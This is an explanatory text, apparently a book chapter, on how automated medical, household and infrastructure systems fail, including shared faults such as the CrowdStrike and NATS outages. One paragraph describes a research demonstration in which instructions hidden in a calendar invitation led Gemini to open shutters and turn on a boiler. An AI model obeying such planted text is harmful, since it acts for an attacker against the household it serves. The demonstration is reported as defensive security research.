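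Software can lose accuracy in this way without any fault in its code. The network learned patterns from the old hospital, and a new one may have older patients, a different scanner or a different habit of ordering blood tests. Sometimes the network has also learned from doctors' decisions. Epic's first version used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics for sepsis already suspects it. An alert that arrives afterwards can score well in a study and still be useless on the ward. A 2024 analysis from Michigan found that the score did well when the researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay, but ranked patients little better than chance when they used only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

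Epic revised the alert in 2022. The new version relies less on antibiotic orders and uses a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also advises each hospital to train the model on its own patients before using it. Local training deals with the main cause of the failure, but it also gives each hospital a somewhat different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the alert will work at another.

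Language models have this problem too, despite being general. Agweyu and colleagues warn that most of their training text comes from rich countries' health systems, so they may be wrong about which diseases are common in Nairobi or which drugs a clinic there can get. A buyer can test for this cheaply by running the software for a few months while nobody acts on its output, then comparing that output with what the patients turned out to have. The screening calculation should use the sensitivity and specificity measured in this local test.

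### Where the software matches experts

Software has shown expert-level performance most convincingly on narrow questions about images. In clinics like those in its trial, it can decide on its own whether to refer patients for diabetic eye disease. For mammograms, the evidence supports replacing two radiologists with software and one radiologist, and the Spanish trial gives decent support for letting software clear the easiest ones on its own. Computers have read heart traces, Kurzweil's example, for decades, but hospitals still expect a doctor to check the readings.

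Language models now clearly beat unaided generalists at diagnosing hard written test cases from symptoms. In working clinics they have given mostly safe advice and improved the records, but no trial described here shows that they made patients healthier. The trials are recent and the models are changing quickly, so this doesn't mean that they can't help. Still, no comparable trial supports using them to replace a doctor's judgement rather than add to it.

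### Insulin pumps that dose by themselves

Automated insulin delivery combines diagnosis and treatment in a single loop, and nobody checks each decision. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. A sensor under the skin estimates their glucose every five minutes and sends the reading by short-range radio to a pump, which adjusts the dose. The loop does not need the internet, which carries only records and updates.

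Control-IQ, a widely used American system, predicts blood glucose half an hour ahead and adjusts an insulin pump accordingly. If the prediction is between about 112 and 160 milligrams per decilitre, the pump keeps to its programmed background rate. Above 160 it delivers more insulin, and above 180 it can add a correction dose, at most once an hour. Below 112 it delivers less, and below 70 it stops. Users still have to enter their meals, because food raises blood glucose faster than insulin under the skin can lower it.

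In a six-month randomised trial published in 2019, 112 people used this system and 56 used a sensor and a pump that they controlled themselves. The share of time spent in the healthy glucose range, from 70 to 180 mg/dL, rose from 61% to 71% in the first group and stayed at 59% in the second, a difference of about 2.6 hours a day. People using the automatic system also spent less time with dangerously low glucose, so the improvement didn't come from giving too much insulin. The trial is good evidence that a machine can do a continuous medical task better than patients managing it by hand.

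The weak point of an automated insulin system is its sensor. Suppose someone's glucose is 120 but the sensor reads 220. The system aims for 110 and gives 60% of the calculated correction, and one unit of insulin lowers the person's glucose by 50. The full correction would be 2.2 units, so the pump gives about 1.3. That lowers the true level by about 66, to 54, which is low enough to cause confusion. If the sensor keeps reading high, the pump may give another dose an hour later. Insulin can't be removed once it has been delivered, and the usual remedy is to eat sugar, which requires the person to be awake and to notice the problem.

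A reading that is too low does harm more slowly, because the pump withholds insulin and glucose climbs for hours. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its Libre 3 sensors were reading falsely low, and said it had received reports of seven deaths that might be connected with the fault. A lost signal is easier to handle, since the pump can return to its programmed rate. Like MCAS on the 737 MAX, most of these systems rely on a single sensor. Their caps on dose size limit the harm a wrong reading can cause, and the user can check a suspicious reading with a finger-prick test.

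In a slower kind of loop, patients inject the drug themselves. Medical Economics cites a 2023 trial in which people with type 2 diabetes took dosing advice from a voice assistant. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those under ordinary care.

### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

In January 2026 Utah allowed the company Doctronic to use a chatbot to renew prescriptions. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) describes the programme as the first of its kind approved by a state. It covers only renewals, so a person must have written the first prescription (Quarles, *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*). The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about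 medical history. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers doubtful cases to a human.

Utah allows Doctronic's system to renew prescriptions without a doctor once doctors have checked the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Reviewers then look at a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A renewal costs the patient $4. KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that doctors were still checking every order in July, though the company expected to move to full automation soon.

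Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the programme. Their chairman says they learned of it from the news, and none of the five AI specialists who oversee it is a doctor. The state continued the programme and told Reason that it was looking into outside auditors (*Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*, 2026). Doctors have an interest in who may prescribe, but their concern about particular drugs is serious. The list of 190 drugs includes anticoagulants, which can be dangerous for someone with a stomach ulcer, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*. Utah has already removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeat, after safety complaints. The head of its AI office says the chatbot errs towards caution and often refers unclear cases to doctors.

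Doctronic points to a study in which its first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan in 99.2%. To renew a prescription, however, the chatbot has to find out whether anything has changed since a doctor last decided that the drug was safe, which those figures don't measure. Much of that depends on what the patient remembers to mention, so the patient's answers are the equivalent of the glucose sensor. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's health record, and weighed the advantages against how much information is available in ordinary renewals. For a drug such as an anticoagulant, the case for requiring access to the record seems strong.

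The checking rule is also weaker than it looks. A perfect record over 250 renewals shows, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1.2% contain a serious error. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 78% chance that the first 250 renewals contained no such error, and the system would then work alone. Over the next 10,000 renewals it would make about ten serious errors, and a 10% sample would catch one of them on average. Utah could do much better by reviewing every renewal of the riskiest drugs for a longer period, and by checking hospital records for bleeding among patients whose anticoagulants the chatbot renewed.

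## Checking connected household appliances

Holding a room at a steady temperature takes no expertise, and thermostats did it well long before they had network connections. A buyer can usually assume that an appliance can do its basic job, and ask whether it will keep doing it when the connection, the maker's server or the latest update fails.

### The path of one command

When someone in bed tells a smart speaker to set the bedroom heater to 19°C, the command may pass through two companies' data centres before it reaches the heater three metres away.

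| Stage | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Records the words and sends them to the voice company's server | The Wi-Fi is down |
| Voice company's server | Turns the words into a device, an action and a number | It picks the bathroom heater, or 90 instead of 19 |
| Link between the companies | Passes on the request, with proof that the owner connected the two accounts | The permission has expired |
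| Heater maker's server | Checks that the account owns this heater and stores the new setting | The database is unreachable, or the ownership check is missing |
| Connection to the home | Carries the message to the router and sometimes through a hub | The message gets lost or arrives late |
| Heater | Saves the setting, compares it with the room and switches the element | The setting doesn't save, or the switch sticks |
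| Report back | Sends the heater's actual state to the app | The app shows what the owner asked for, whatever the heater did |

A tap in the maker's phone app skips the first three stages but depends on all the others.

Small faults along this path are common. The thermostat maker Mysa's *Release notes* for early 2026 list fixes for false logouts after brief network glitches, errors in setting up the messaging link, and half-degree settings that didn't persist. In a forum post from the same year, *Device commands not working after firmware update to 61.6*, an owner described two thermostats that reported the temperature correctly but went back to their old settings after every change. Their hub operated the front door lock without trouble. The owner suspected a hub update, but this is one unconfirmed report.

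Small failure rates at each stage add up to a noticeable one for the whole sequence. If each of the seven stages works 99.9% of the time (an illustrative figure) and they fail independently, the whole sequence works 99.3% of the time. A household that gives four commands a day would then see a failure about every five weeks.

For a lock, a wrong report can be worse than a lost command. The motor may run while the bolt jams against a misaligned frame, so an app that relies on the motor may wrongly show "locked". The lock needs a sensor on the bolt itself. Late commands are also a hazard, because an "unlock" message that arrives an hour late may unlock an empty house. Engineers can give each command an expiry time. They can also make commands safe to repeat by using "lock" instead of "change state", because sending "change state" twice leaves the door as it was.

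### Local control and the thermal cut-out

With local control, the appliance stores its settings and runs its control loop in the home, so only someone who is away needs most of that path. *Resideo smart home thermostats lost remote function during winter cold* describes a long server fault at Resideo, which makes Honeywell Home thermostats. Customers complained about losing the remote control they had paid for, but their thermostats still followed the preset heating schedules.

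An appliance's buttons may not work without an internet connection. Eight Sleep's water-heated and water-cooled mattress covers had temperature buttons, but pressing them did nothing when the covers were offline, according to *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea*. A buyer can check for this by switching off the router, restarting the appliance and trying every basic function. The restart matters because some devices fetch their settings when they start up.

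Local software can still go wrong, and a heater that stays on can start a fire. Most electric heaters therefore contain a thermal cut-out, a small switch that often uses a disc made of two bonded metals. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, and at a fixed temperature the disc snaps into the opposite curve and pulls two contacts apart. All the current for the heating element passes through those contacts, so the cut-out stops the heater from overheating even if the processor crashes, a stranger sends a false command or the main switch welds shut.

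The cut-out offers better protection than software because it has to do one thing at one temperature, and no message can change that temperature. That also makes it possible for a manufacturer to test it, as the earlier heater example showed. A promise that software is reliable has to cover every state the program can reach, every future update and everyone who might gain access to it.

The cut-out senses heat only where it sits, and it can't warm a cold house. Protection against cold needs a switch wired in parallel with the controller, so that it can turn the heating on by itself. Some central heating systems have such a switch, called a frost thermostat, often set to about 5°C. It keeps pipes from freezing but leaves the house too cold to live in.

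### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Many appliance makers rent their servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS). On 20 October 2025, a fault at its data centres in northern Virginia disabled products from otherwise unrelated companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the automatic updating of records in the domain name system (DNS), which turns the names computers use to find one another into numeric addresses. One AWS program regularly wrote new lists of addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other services rely. Three independent copies of a second program applied the lists, so that updates could continue if one copy failed.

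Just before the outage, one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it finished, another copy had applied a much newer list and begun deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new list with its old one. The clean-up deleted that list because it was old, even though it was now in use, so the database's name no longer led to any address. The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the three copies could repair. AWS had added the copies for reliability, but this fault could not have happened with only one copy.

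The record went blank at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, or 2:48 am in New York. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 am Pacific. The last services recovered almost 12 hours later, because the first failure had set off others:

- The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its regular contact with many of them. When the database came back, it tried to restore contact with so many that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers had to limit incoming work and restart machines selectively.
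- New virtual servers then went into service before their network settings had reached them. They failed their health checks, and automatic systems removed working equipment until engineers switched that response off.

Users reported that Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers stopped working during an Amazon cloud outage, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). MacTrast's *AWS outage caused 2000 smart beds to overheat and get stuck* (2025) reports that Eight Sleep's beds were stuck on their last active setting, so some overheated and others stopped cooling. Newser's *AWS Outage Made Smart Bed Owners Sweat* (2025) adds that some locked upright, flashed their lights or sounded alarms. Eight Sleep's chief executive apologised, and within days the company added Bluetooth control from a phone, which it could evidently have offered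 before the outage.

A service whose only failure in a year was a 14.5-hour outage would still have been available 99.8% of the time. That is acceptable for a doorbell, but the average is irrelevant for a machine that someone needs in order to breathe, because the missing hours came all at once.

### When an update stops the appliance

Local control doesn't protect against a bad update, which changes the software inside the appliance. The best-known early case involved thermostats made by Nest, which Google then owned. In December 2015 Nest sent out an update with a fault that, according to its co-founder, didn't show up for about two weeks (The Register (2016)). In January thermostats began draining their batteries and shutting down. *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, published by NDTV, includes the account of a New York Times writer who had set his thermostat to 70°F overnight.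 He woke at 4 am to a crying baby and found that the thermostat was dead and the room had fallen to 64°F.

A thermostat with a flat battery can't download a repair, so owners had to revive theirs by hand. Nest never said how many had failed. Companies often update a few homes first and watch for trouble, but if they watch for only a week, they will miss a fault that takes two weeks to appear, as Nest's did, and send it to everyone. Google's *Learn about Nest thermostat software update history* now says that some updates take a few weeks to reach every unit, which gives slow faults more time to appear.

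In the latest comparable failure, which was worse for the people affected, some of Samsung's Bespoke AI refrigerators in South Korea stopped cooling on 22 September 2026 after an update. Digital Trends' *Samsung’s AI fridge update went so badly that some refrigerators stopped refrigerating* reports that Samsung had sent internal test software to customers by mistake. Origo's *Egy szoftverfrissítés után leálltak a Samsung okoshűtői, az összes étel megromlott* (2026) reports that turning the power off and on didn't help some owners and that technicians replaced circuit boards in some units.

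A Samsung firmware update disabled refrigerators in South Korea two days before the harvest festival of Chuseok, when families fill them with food. Samsung promised to restore every unit by 24 September, but some customers heard that no technician could come until 1 or 7 October (Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's disastrous firmware update bricks refrigerators ahead of South Korean holiday*). One customer threw away 20 kg of food. Tom's Hardware puts the number of users affected in the thousands, but Samsung hasn't given a figure.

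A refrigerator needs very little software to keep food cold. If a separate thermostat had been able to run the compressor, the same mistake would have disabled only the screen and the automatic door. Several people discovered the failure only hours later, so a battery-powered temperature alarm would have saved some of the food.

Refusing updates doesn't reliably protect an appliance. A June 2026 update disabled some Philips Hue hubs, which control lights, mostly those whose owners had kept automatic updates off for a long time and then updated manually. The company counted fewer than 100 cases worldwide, according to Android Authority's *There's finally a fix for this device-killing smart home glitch* (2026). Security flaws also remain unfixed without updates, and every appliance stops getting updates once its maker ends support. Engadget's *What Happens After Your Smart Fridge Stops Getting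 Software Updates?* cites a Consumer Reports finding that only three of 21 smart appliance brands guaranteed support for a stated period, although most shoppers expect a refrigerator to last at least ten years.

### How outsiders take control

The easiest way into many devices is through a password that is too simple or that the owner never changed. If 1% of a million devices shared the same password (an illustrative figure), an intruder who tried it once on each would get into 10,000 of them. In November 2025 South Korean police announced the arrest of four people suspected of breaking into more than 120,000 cameras in homes and businesses. Many of the cameras had simple passwords. Those cameras could only show an intruder what was in view, but a weak password on a heater or lock would let an intruder operate it.

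A strong password does not protect an appliance from other users if the maker's server fails to check which appliances each user owns. Early in 2026, a man who wanted to drive his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller found that the server also accepted his login for other people's machines. Tom's Hardware reports that he accidentally gained control of more than 6,700 of them. He reported the flaw, and DJI fixed it on the server. The owners had not caused the flaw and could not have detected or repaired it.

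Assistants based on language models have added a third route. These models receive the user's requests and the documents they read as one stream of text, so they can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. In August 2025 researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach demonstrated this on Google's Gemini by hiding instructions in a calendar invitation. Gemini read the invitation when the user asked for a summary of the week's events. After a later, innocent reply from the user, it opened the shutters or turned on the boiler in a real apartment. The researchers had warned Google months earlier, and Google added defences, including more requests for confirmation.

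This was a demonstration, and nobody has shown that criminals used the method on homes. Better text filtering can make the mistake rarer but can't eliminate it. Restricting what the assistant can do is a firmer protection. For example, it could be allowed to lock a door, while someone would have to type a code at the door to unlock it.

### Switching 100,000 heaters at once

One hijacked heater is a problem for one household, but a flaw in a maker's server could give an outsider all of them. If 100,000 appliances of 3 kW each switch on together, demand rises by 300 MW:

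100,000 × 3 kW = 300,000 kW = 300 MW

This is an upper limit. If 30,000 of them were already heating, the rise would be 210 MW.

Whether 300 MW matters depends on the size of the grid. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the extra energy comes at first from the spinning generators, which slow down, and the grid's frequency falls. The initial rate is roughly

rate of fall = f × ΔP / (2 × H × P)

where f is the normal frequency, ΔP the extra demand, P the generating capacity running and H the number of seconds for which the generators' stored energy could supply their full output. Take an island with 1,000 MW running, f at 50 Hz and H at 4 seconds, all illustrative. The frequency starts to fall by about 1.9 Hz per second, and many grids begin cutting off customers when it is about 1 Hz too low, so operators would have around half a second. On a grid with 300,000 MW running, the same jump lowers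 the frequency by only 0.006 Hz per second. Continental Europe keeps reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, ten times as much.

Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated such attacks in *BlackIoT*. On a small test grid, a 30% jump in demand shut down all three generators. Causing that jump would take about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 electric water heaters. In their model of the Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak, a rise of only 1%, which would take about 210,000 air conditioners, overloaded some lines, and the failures spread until 86% of demand went unmet.

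Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied in 2019 with *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, which modelled the protective equipment in much more detail on a large North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points. The simulated attacks could split the grid and force it to disconnect some customers, but the protections let it withstand many kinds of attack without a general blackout. This is the more convincing result for large grids, because real grids have these protections, but it is less reassuring for a small island. The customers a grid disconnects to save the rest still lose their power, including anyone with medical equipment at home.

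A maker could cause the same jump in demand without any attack by scheduling every water heater to start at midnight, when cheap electricity begins. Random delays largely solve this. If the starts are spread over ten minutes, a 300 MW increase in demand builds at 0.5 MW per second, which generators can follow much more easily. However, an intruder who controls the software may be able to remove the delay.

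### When an appliance becomes critical

An appliance performs a critical function when its failure can cause serious harm before someone notices and puts it right. With heating, the time available depends on the house, which cools quickly at first and then more slowly:

T = T_out + (T_start − T_out) × e^(−t/τ)

Here τ describes how well the house holds heat. With illustrative values of 40 hours for τ, 20°C indoors at the start and −5°C outside, the house falls below 18°C, the World Health Organization's recommended minimum, in a little over three hours. It reaches 12°C after 15 hours and 0°C after 64. A healthy adult can put on a coat and buy a fan heater, but someone frail and alone may be in danger by the next morning, and the pipes in an empty holiday home could burst before anyone visits. Green Building Advisor's *Nest glitch leaves some homeowners cold* mentioned both risks in 2016.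 If the repair takes as long as some Samsung customers were told to expect, the household needs a second source of heat.

Medical equipment such as a ventilator or an oxygen concentrator is critical all the time. It should never draw power through a smart plug, because an outsider or a bad update could switch the plug off. A refrigerator can also become critical if it holds medicine that spoils when warm and the patient can't quickly replace.

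A lock can fail dangerously by letting a stranger in or by trapping someone during a fire. An inside handle that always opens the door mechanically prevents people from being trapped, and a physical key lets the owner in when the electronics fail.

Smoke alarms leave the least time to deal with a failure, since a fire can make a room deadly within minutes. A dead alarm is also easy to miss, because a working one is just as silent until there is a fire. The sensor, battery and siren must therefore work together inside the alarm, and the network should only send an extra warning to a phone. The owner still has to press the test button regularly, because an "online" status in the app only means that the alarm is connected.

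## Looking for faults that would strike many machines at once

A household can keep a spare thermostat in case one fails, but if both are the same model, one bad update can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Duplication works well against wear because two pumps rarely wear out at the same time. But every copy contains the same design faults, so copies that receive the same input are likely to fail together. For this reason, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA report, warns that duplication doesn't necessarily work as well for software as it does for hardware.

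### The beta factor

Suppose a control channel fails once in 10,000 hours, and an engineer installs two, either of which can do the job alone. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 100 million, as with the heater and its cut-out switch.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from causes that hit both at once. This share is the beta factor, written β. If p is the failure rate of one channel, the pair fails at a rate of roughly

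β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

The first term is 5 in a million. The second is about 1 in 100 million, too small to matter. The pair therefore fails about 500 times as often as it would if the channels failed independently, and is only 20 times as reliable as a single channel.

A third channel barely helps if the shared causes hit all three:

| Share of failures that are shared | Two channels, failures per hour | Three channels, failures per hour |
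|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a trillion |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 5% | 5 in a million | 5 in a million |
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

For hardware, engineers usually estimate β with a checklist that covers, for example, whether the channels have separate power supplies and whether the same technician services both. The estimate is often a few per cent. When two copies of one program receive the same data, β for a design fault is close to 100%.

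Even with no shared failures, two of these channels would miss the airliner target of one failure in a billion hours. Three could meet it only if β, the fraction of channel failures that are shared, were below one in 100,000. To find one shared failure at that rate, an engineer would need to see about 100,000 channel failures, which would take a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at this level.

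### Does separately written software fail separately?

One way to lower β for software is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the output is chosen by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently, in the 27-program experiment mentioned earlier in the discussion of testing. Students at two American universities worked alone from the same specification for an anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They could use any reference books, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

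The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that they trusted. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. That is ten times the roughly 126 inputs expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

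Many of the shared errors were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program had to use. More than one programmer forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the second point in the calculation can be either between the other two or at one end.

The strongest critic was Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming. He and his former students blamed the faults on a "casual programming process" and argued that a stricter one would have removed most of them. They also said their own experiments had given different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, and that UCLA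 had never tested for independence. A NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, did test for it and found that failures weren't independent.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger case, though their experiment used students and short programs, which limits how far its results apply to industry. They never claimed that voting was useless, and in their data it helped a great deal. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a voting group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on only about one, so a calculation that assumed independence would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of about 40.

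In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected. Many programs made the most common error, which was to draw the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

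Having programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the 387 comes from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, and two good programs can easily outvote a bad one. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because a vote can't correct an error that two members share. Changing the model or the programming language often made no difference, and many pairs written in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. A buyer shouldn't assume that two suppliers' programs are independent, particularly if both suppliers used AI to write them.

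### Why the same average can need different rescuers

Shared faults matter even when each machine works alone. Suppose a city has 10,000 driverless cars running all the time, and each stops independently once in a million hours. A car then stops somewhere in the city about every 100 hours, and one tow truck can deal with it.

Suppose instead that the cars never stop individually, but one fault stops all 10,000 together once in a million hours. The average is still one stopped car per 100 hours. If the city has 50 recovery crews and each needs an hour per car (again illustrative figures), clearing the streets takes 200 hours, or more than eight days. Ambulances would also have to get past the stopped cars. Many of Baidu's robotaxis did stop together in Wuhan.

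The shared fault is also much harder to find in advance. A million hours is 114 years, so a fleet with this fault would have about a 92% chance of running for ten years without showing it. Adding cars speeds up the search for faults triggered by rare street scenes, because more cars meet more scenes. It doesn't help with a fault triggered by something that reaches every car at once, such as an expired security certificate, because 10,000 cars running for an hour then provide only one hour of evidence.

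### The flight plan that stopped both systems

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes how the computer that prepares flight plans for Britain's air traffic controllers handled a Los Angeles to Paris plan it received at 8:32 a.m. on 28 August 2023.

1. The computer had to find where the flight would enter and leave British airspace. It found the entry point correctly.
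2. It then looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates, because a European flight-planning centre had added them later.
3. The next candidate was Deauville in France, with the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
4. The computer therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave Britain long before entering it. It treated the plan as corrupt and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep bad data away from controllers.
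5. The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same mistake and disconnected too.

All this took about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, so the backup could protect against a fire or a failed power supply, which was mainly what it was for. But both systems ran the same software on identical hardware, so the backup gave no protection against this flight plan.

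Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with up to 800 for the computer at busy times. Controllers had four hours of stored data, which gave the engineers some time. But the plan stayed at the front of the queue, so each time they reconnected the system, it received the plan again and shut down. The engineer who could do a full restart on site was at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. More than four hours passed before anyone called the software's supplier, which found a solution in about 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 2:27 pm.

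The review found no safety incident caused by the failure, so the shutdown protected the aircraft. The failure affected more than 700,000 people. Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* says 300,000 had their flights cancelled. The review estimates the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

The operator pointed out that the system had processed more than 15 million plans without meeting this situation, but the software had changed during that time, which makes the record weaker evidence of reliability. Tests in June 2024 showed that the 2018 version contained a check that would have passed the strange plan to a person and carried on with the rest. The supplier left that check out when it rewrote the software in 2021, and the operator hadn't known the check existed.

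A second, separately written program would probably have helped in this case. The operator's design document required the program to handle duplicate codes, and the supplier missed this when writing it, so another team might well have got it right. Separately written software is expensive, though, and the operator knew of no other country that used it for flight plans. A cheaper protection would have been to set aside any plan that had just stopped the main system, instead of giving it to the backup. The operator objected that its software couldn't distinguish one bad plan from a wider problem. The review panel still thought the design should have isolated the plan, and the supplier agreed in hindsight that the backup shouldn't have received it.

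### The CrowdStrike update

The two British systems at least belonged to one organisation, which could have compared them. On 19 July 2024, a fault in CrowdStrike's Falcon security program stopped computers at thousands of organisations that had little else in common. Falcon runs deep inside the Windows operating system to detect intruders, and CrowdStrike frequently sends it new descriptions of what to look for.

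According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the program expected 20 inputs, and that day's update supplied 21. Trying to read the extra input made the program access memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. Earlier updates of the same type had caused no trouble because they accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. SC Media UK reports that nobody had tested an update that required a particular value there.

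CrowdStrike checked updates automatically before release, but a fault in the checking program let the faulty update pass. The company's preliminary account says that it released the update partly because it trusted the checker and partly because earlier updates had worked. It hadn't first sent the update to a small group of customers.

More than eight million computers repeatedly crashed and restarted, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but a computer that crashes on starting can't download a repair, so someone generally had to go to each one. The hospital group Mass General Brigham had 45,000 crashed computers, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. If each repair took ten minutes, repairing them all would take 7,500 hours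 of work.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effect on American hospitals. The researchers were already probing hospitals' internet addresses every few hours to detect ransomware attacks, so they could see which addresses stopped answering. Of 2,232 hospitals, 759 (34%) lost at least one service. They examined 1,098 disrupted services and judged that 239 directly concerned patients, including access to scans and the monitoring of unborn babies. Most services came back within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days.

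The timing leaves little doubt about the cause. One of the two kinds of probe found 128 failures on 19 July, compared with about six a day in the previous fortnight. The study can't show whether any patients were harmed. A service that seems to be down from outside may still work within the hospital, and staff may have managed on paper. The probes would also have missed crashed computers that offered no service to the internet.

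The case shows why choosing two suppliers may not be enough for a hospital buying diagnostic software. If both products run on Windows computers protected by Falcon, one faulty update can stop both. Similarly, if two appliance makers rent servers from the same Amazon data centres, one outage there can disrupt both makers' appliances.

### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft lost a little height. The crew diverted to Tampa, where ambulances took some passengers to hospital. Airbus traced the likely cause to one of the computers that move the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that control pitch and roll. The company concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in that computer when it ran a recent version of its software.

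Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus told airlines to fix the affected aircraft before flying them again, and European regulators made this compulsory. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320-family aircraft in service. Most needed a return to the previous software, which took a few hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. Airlines finished nearly all the work within days, much faster than they could have if each aircraft had needed a different repair.

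Only one aircraft is publicly known to have pitched down in this way, but every aircraft with that software had the same weakness, so regulators couldn't safely leave the others flying. A city that depends on one model of robotaxi, or a hospital that depends on one model of scanner, can likewise lose the use of them all because of an accident somewhere else.

How worrying the fault was depends on its cause, which is uncertain. Space scientists pointed out that the sun was not unusually active on 30 October. Particles from outside the solar system arrive all the time and can also change a bit in a computer's memory. If one of those was responsible, the fault would strike one aircraft here and there, whereas a solar storm could raise the risk for many aircraft on the same afternoon. If radiation wasn't involved, going back to the old software may not have removed the real cause. Airbus's public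 statements didn't contain enough detail to establish which explanation was right.

### When every receiver hears the same wrong signal

Machines that depend on the same outside signal can also fail together, even if none of them has a fault. Navigation satellites are about 20,000 km away, and their signals are so weak on arrival that a small transmitter can drown them out (jamming). A more elaborate transmitter can imitate the signals and give receivers a false position (spoofing).

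Carrying a second receiver doesn't protect against jamming or spoofing. Jamming makes both receivers lose the signal, and spoofing may make both report the same wrong position. Spoofing is worse because a computer that compares the two receivers will find that they agree. The same weakness appeared in automatic landing, where three autopilots can all follow one distorted radio beam.

In April 2024, interference with satellite navigation made two Finnair flights to Tartu, Estonia, turn back on consecutive evenings. The airport's landing procedures relied on satellite signals, and the airline suspended the route for a month while the airport introduced a procedure that didn't. Most larger airports also have ground-based radio beams, so their passengers may never notice the interference. Interference could also make Garmin's emergency landing system unavailable to every aircraft in an area just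 when one needed it.

A useful backup for satellite navigation has to get its position from a source other than the satellites. Airliners carry inertial sensors, which calculate position by adding up the aircraft's movements, though their error grows with time. A robotaxi can match its lidar scans to a stored map. But satellites also supply the exact time, which many mobile networks use to keep their transmitters synchronized. Long interference with the satellite signals could therefore affect the connection to a robotaxi's remote assistants even if the car could still determine its position.

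### How to list what the machines share

After the flight-plan failure, the British operator said its systems changed so often that keeping an up-to-date map of them was "effectively impossible". It classed this as a minor finding, but the review panel rightly called it major, because nobody can look for shared faults among connections that haven't been recorded. A buyer doesn't need a complete map, only a much shorter list for one critical function.

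The buyer first lists everything the function needs, including the backup and whatever people would use to rescue or repair the machines. Beside each item, the buyer writes its supplier, the software and version it runs, the data it relies on, the signals it receives from outside and everyone who can send it an update. Suppliers have to answer the same questions about their own suppliers, because a hospital that buys a scanner may not know which cloud company or security program comes with it.

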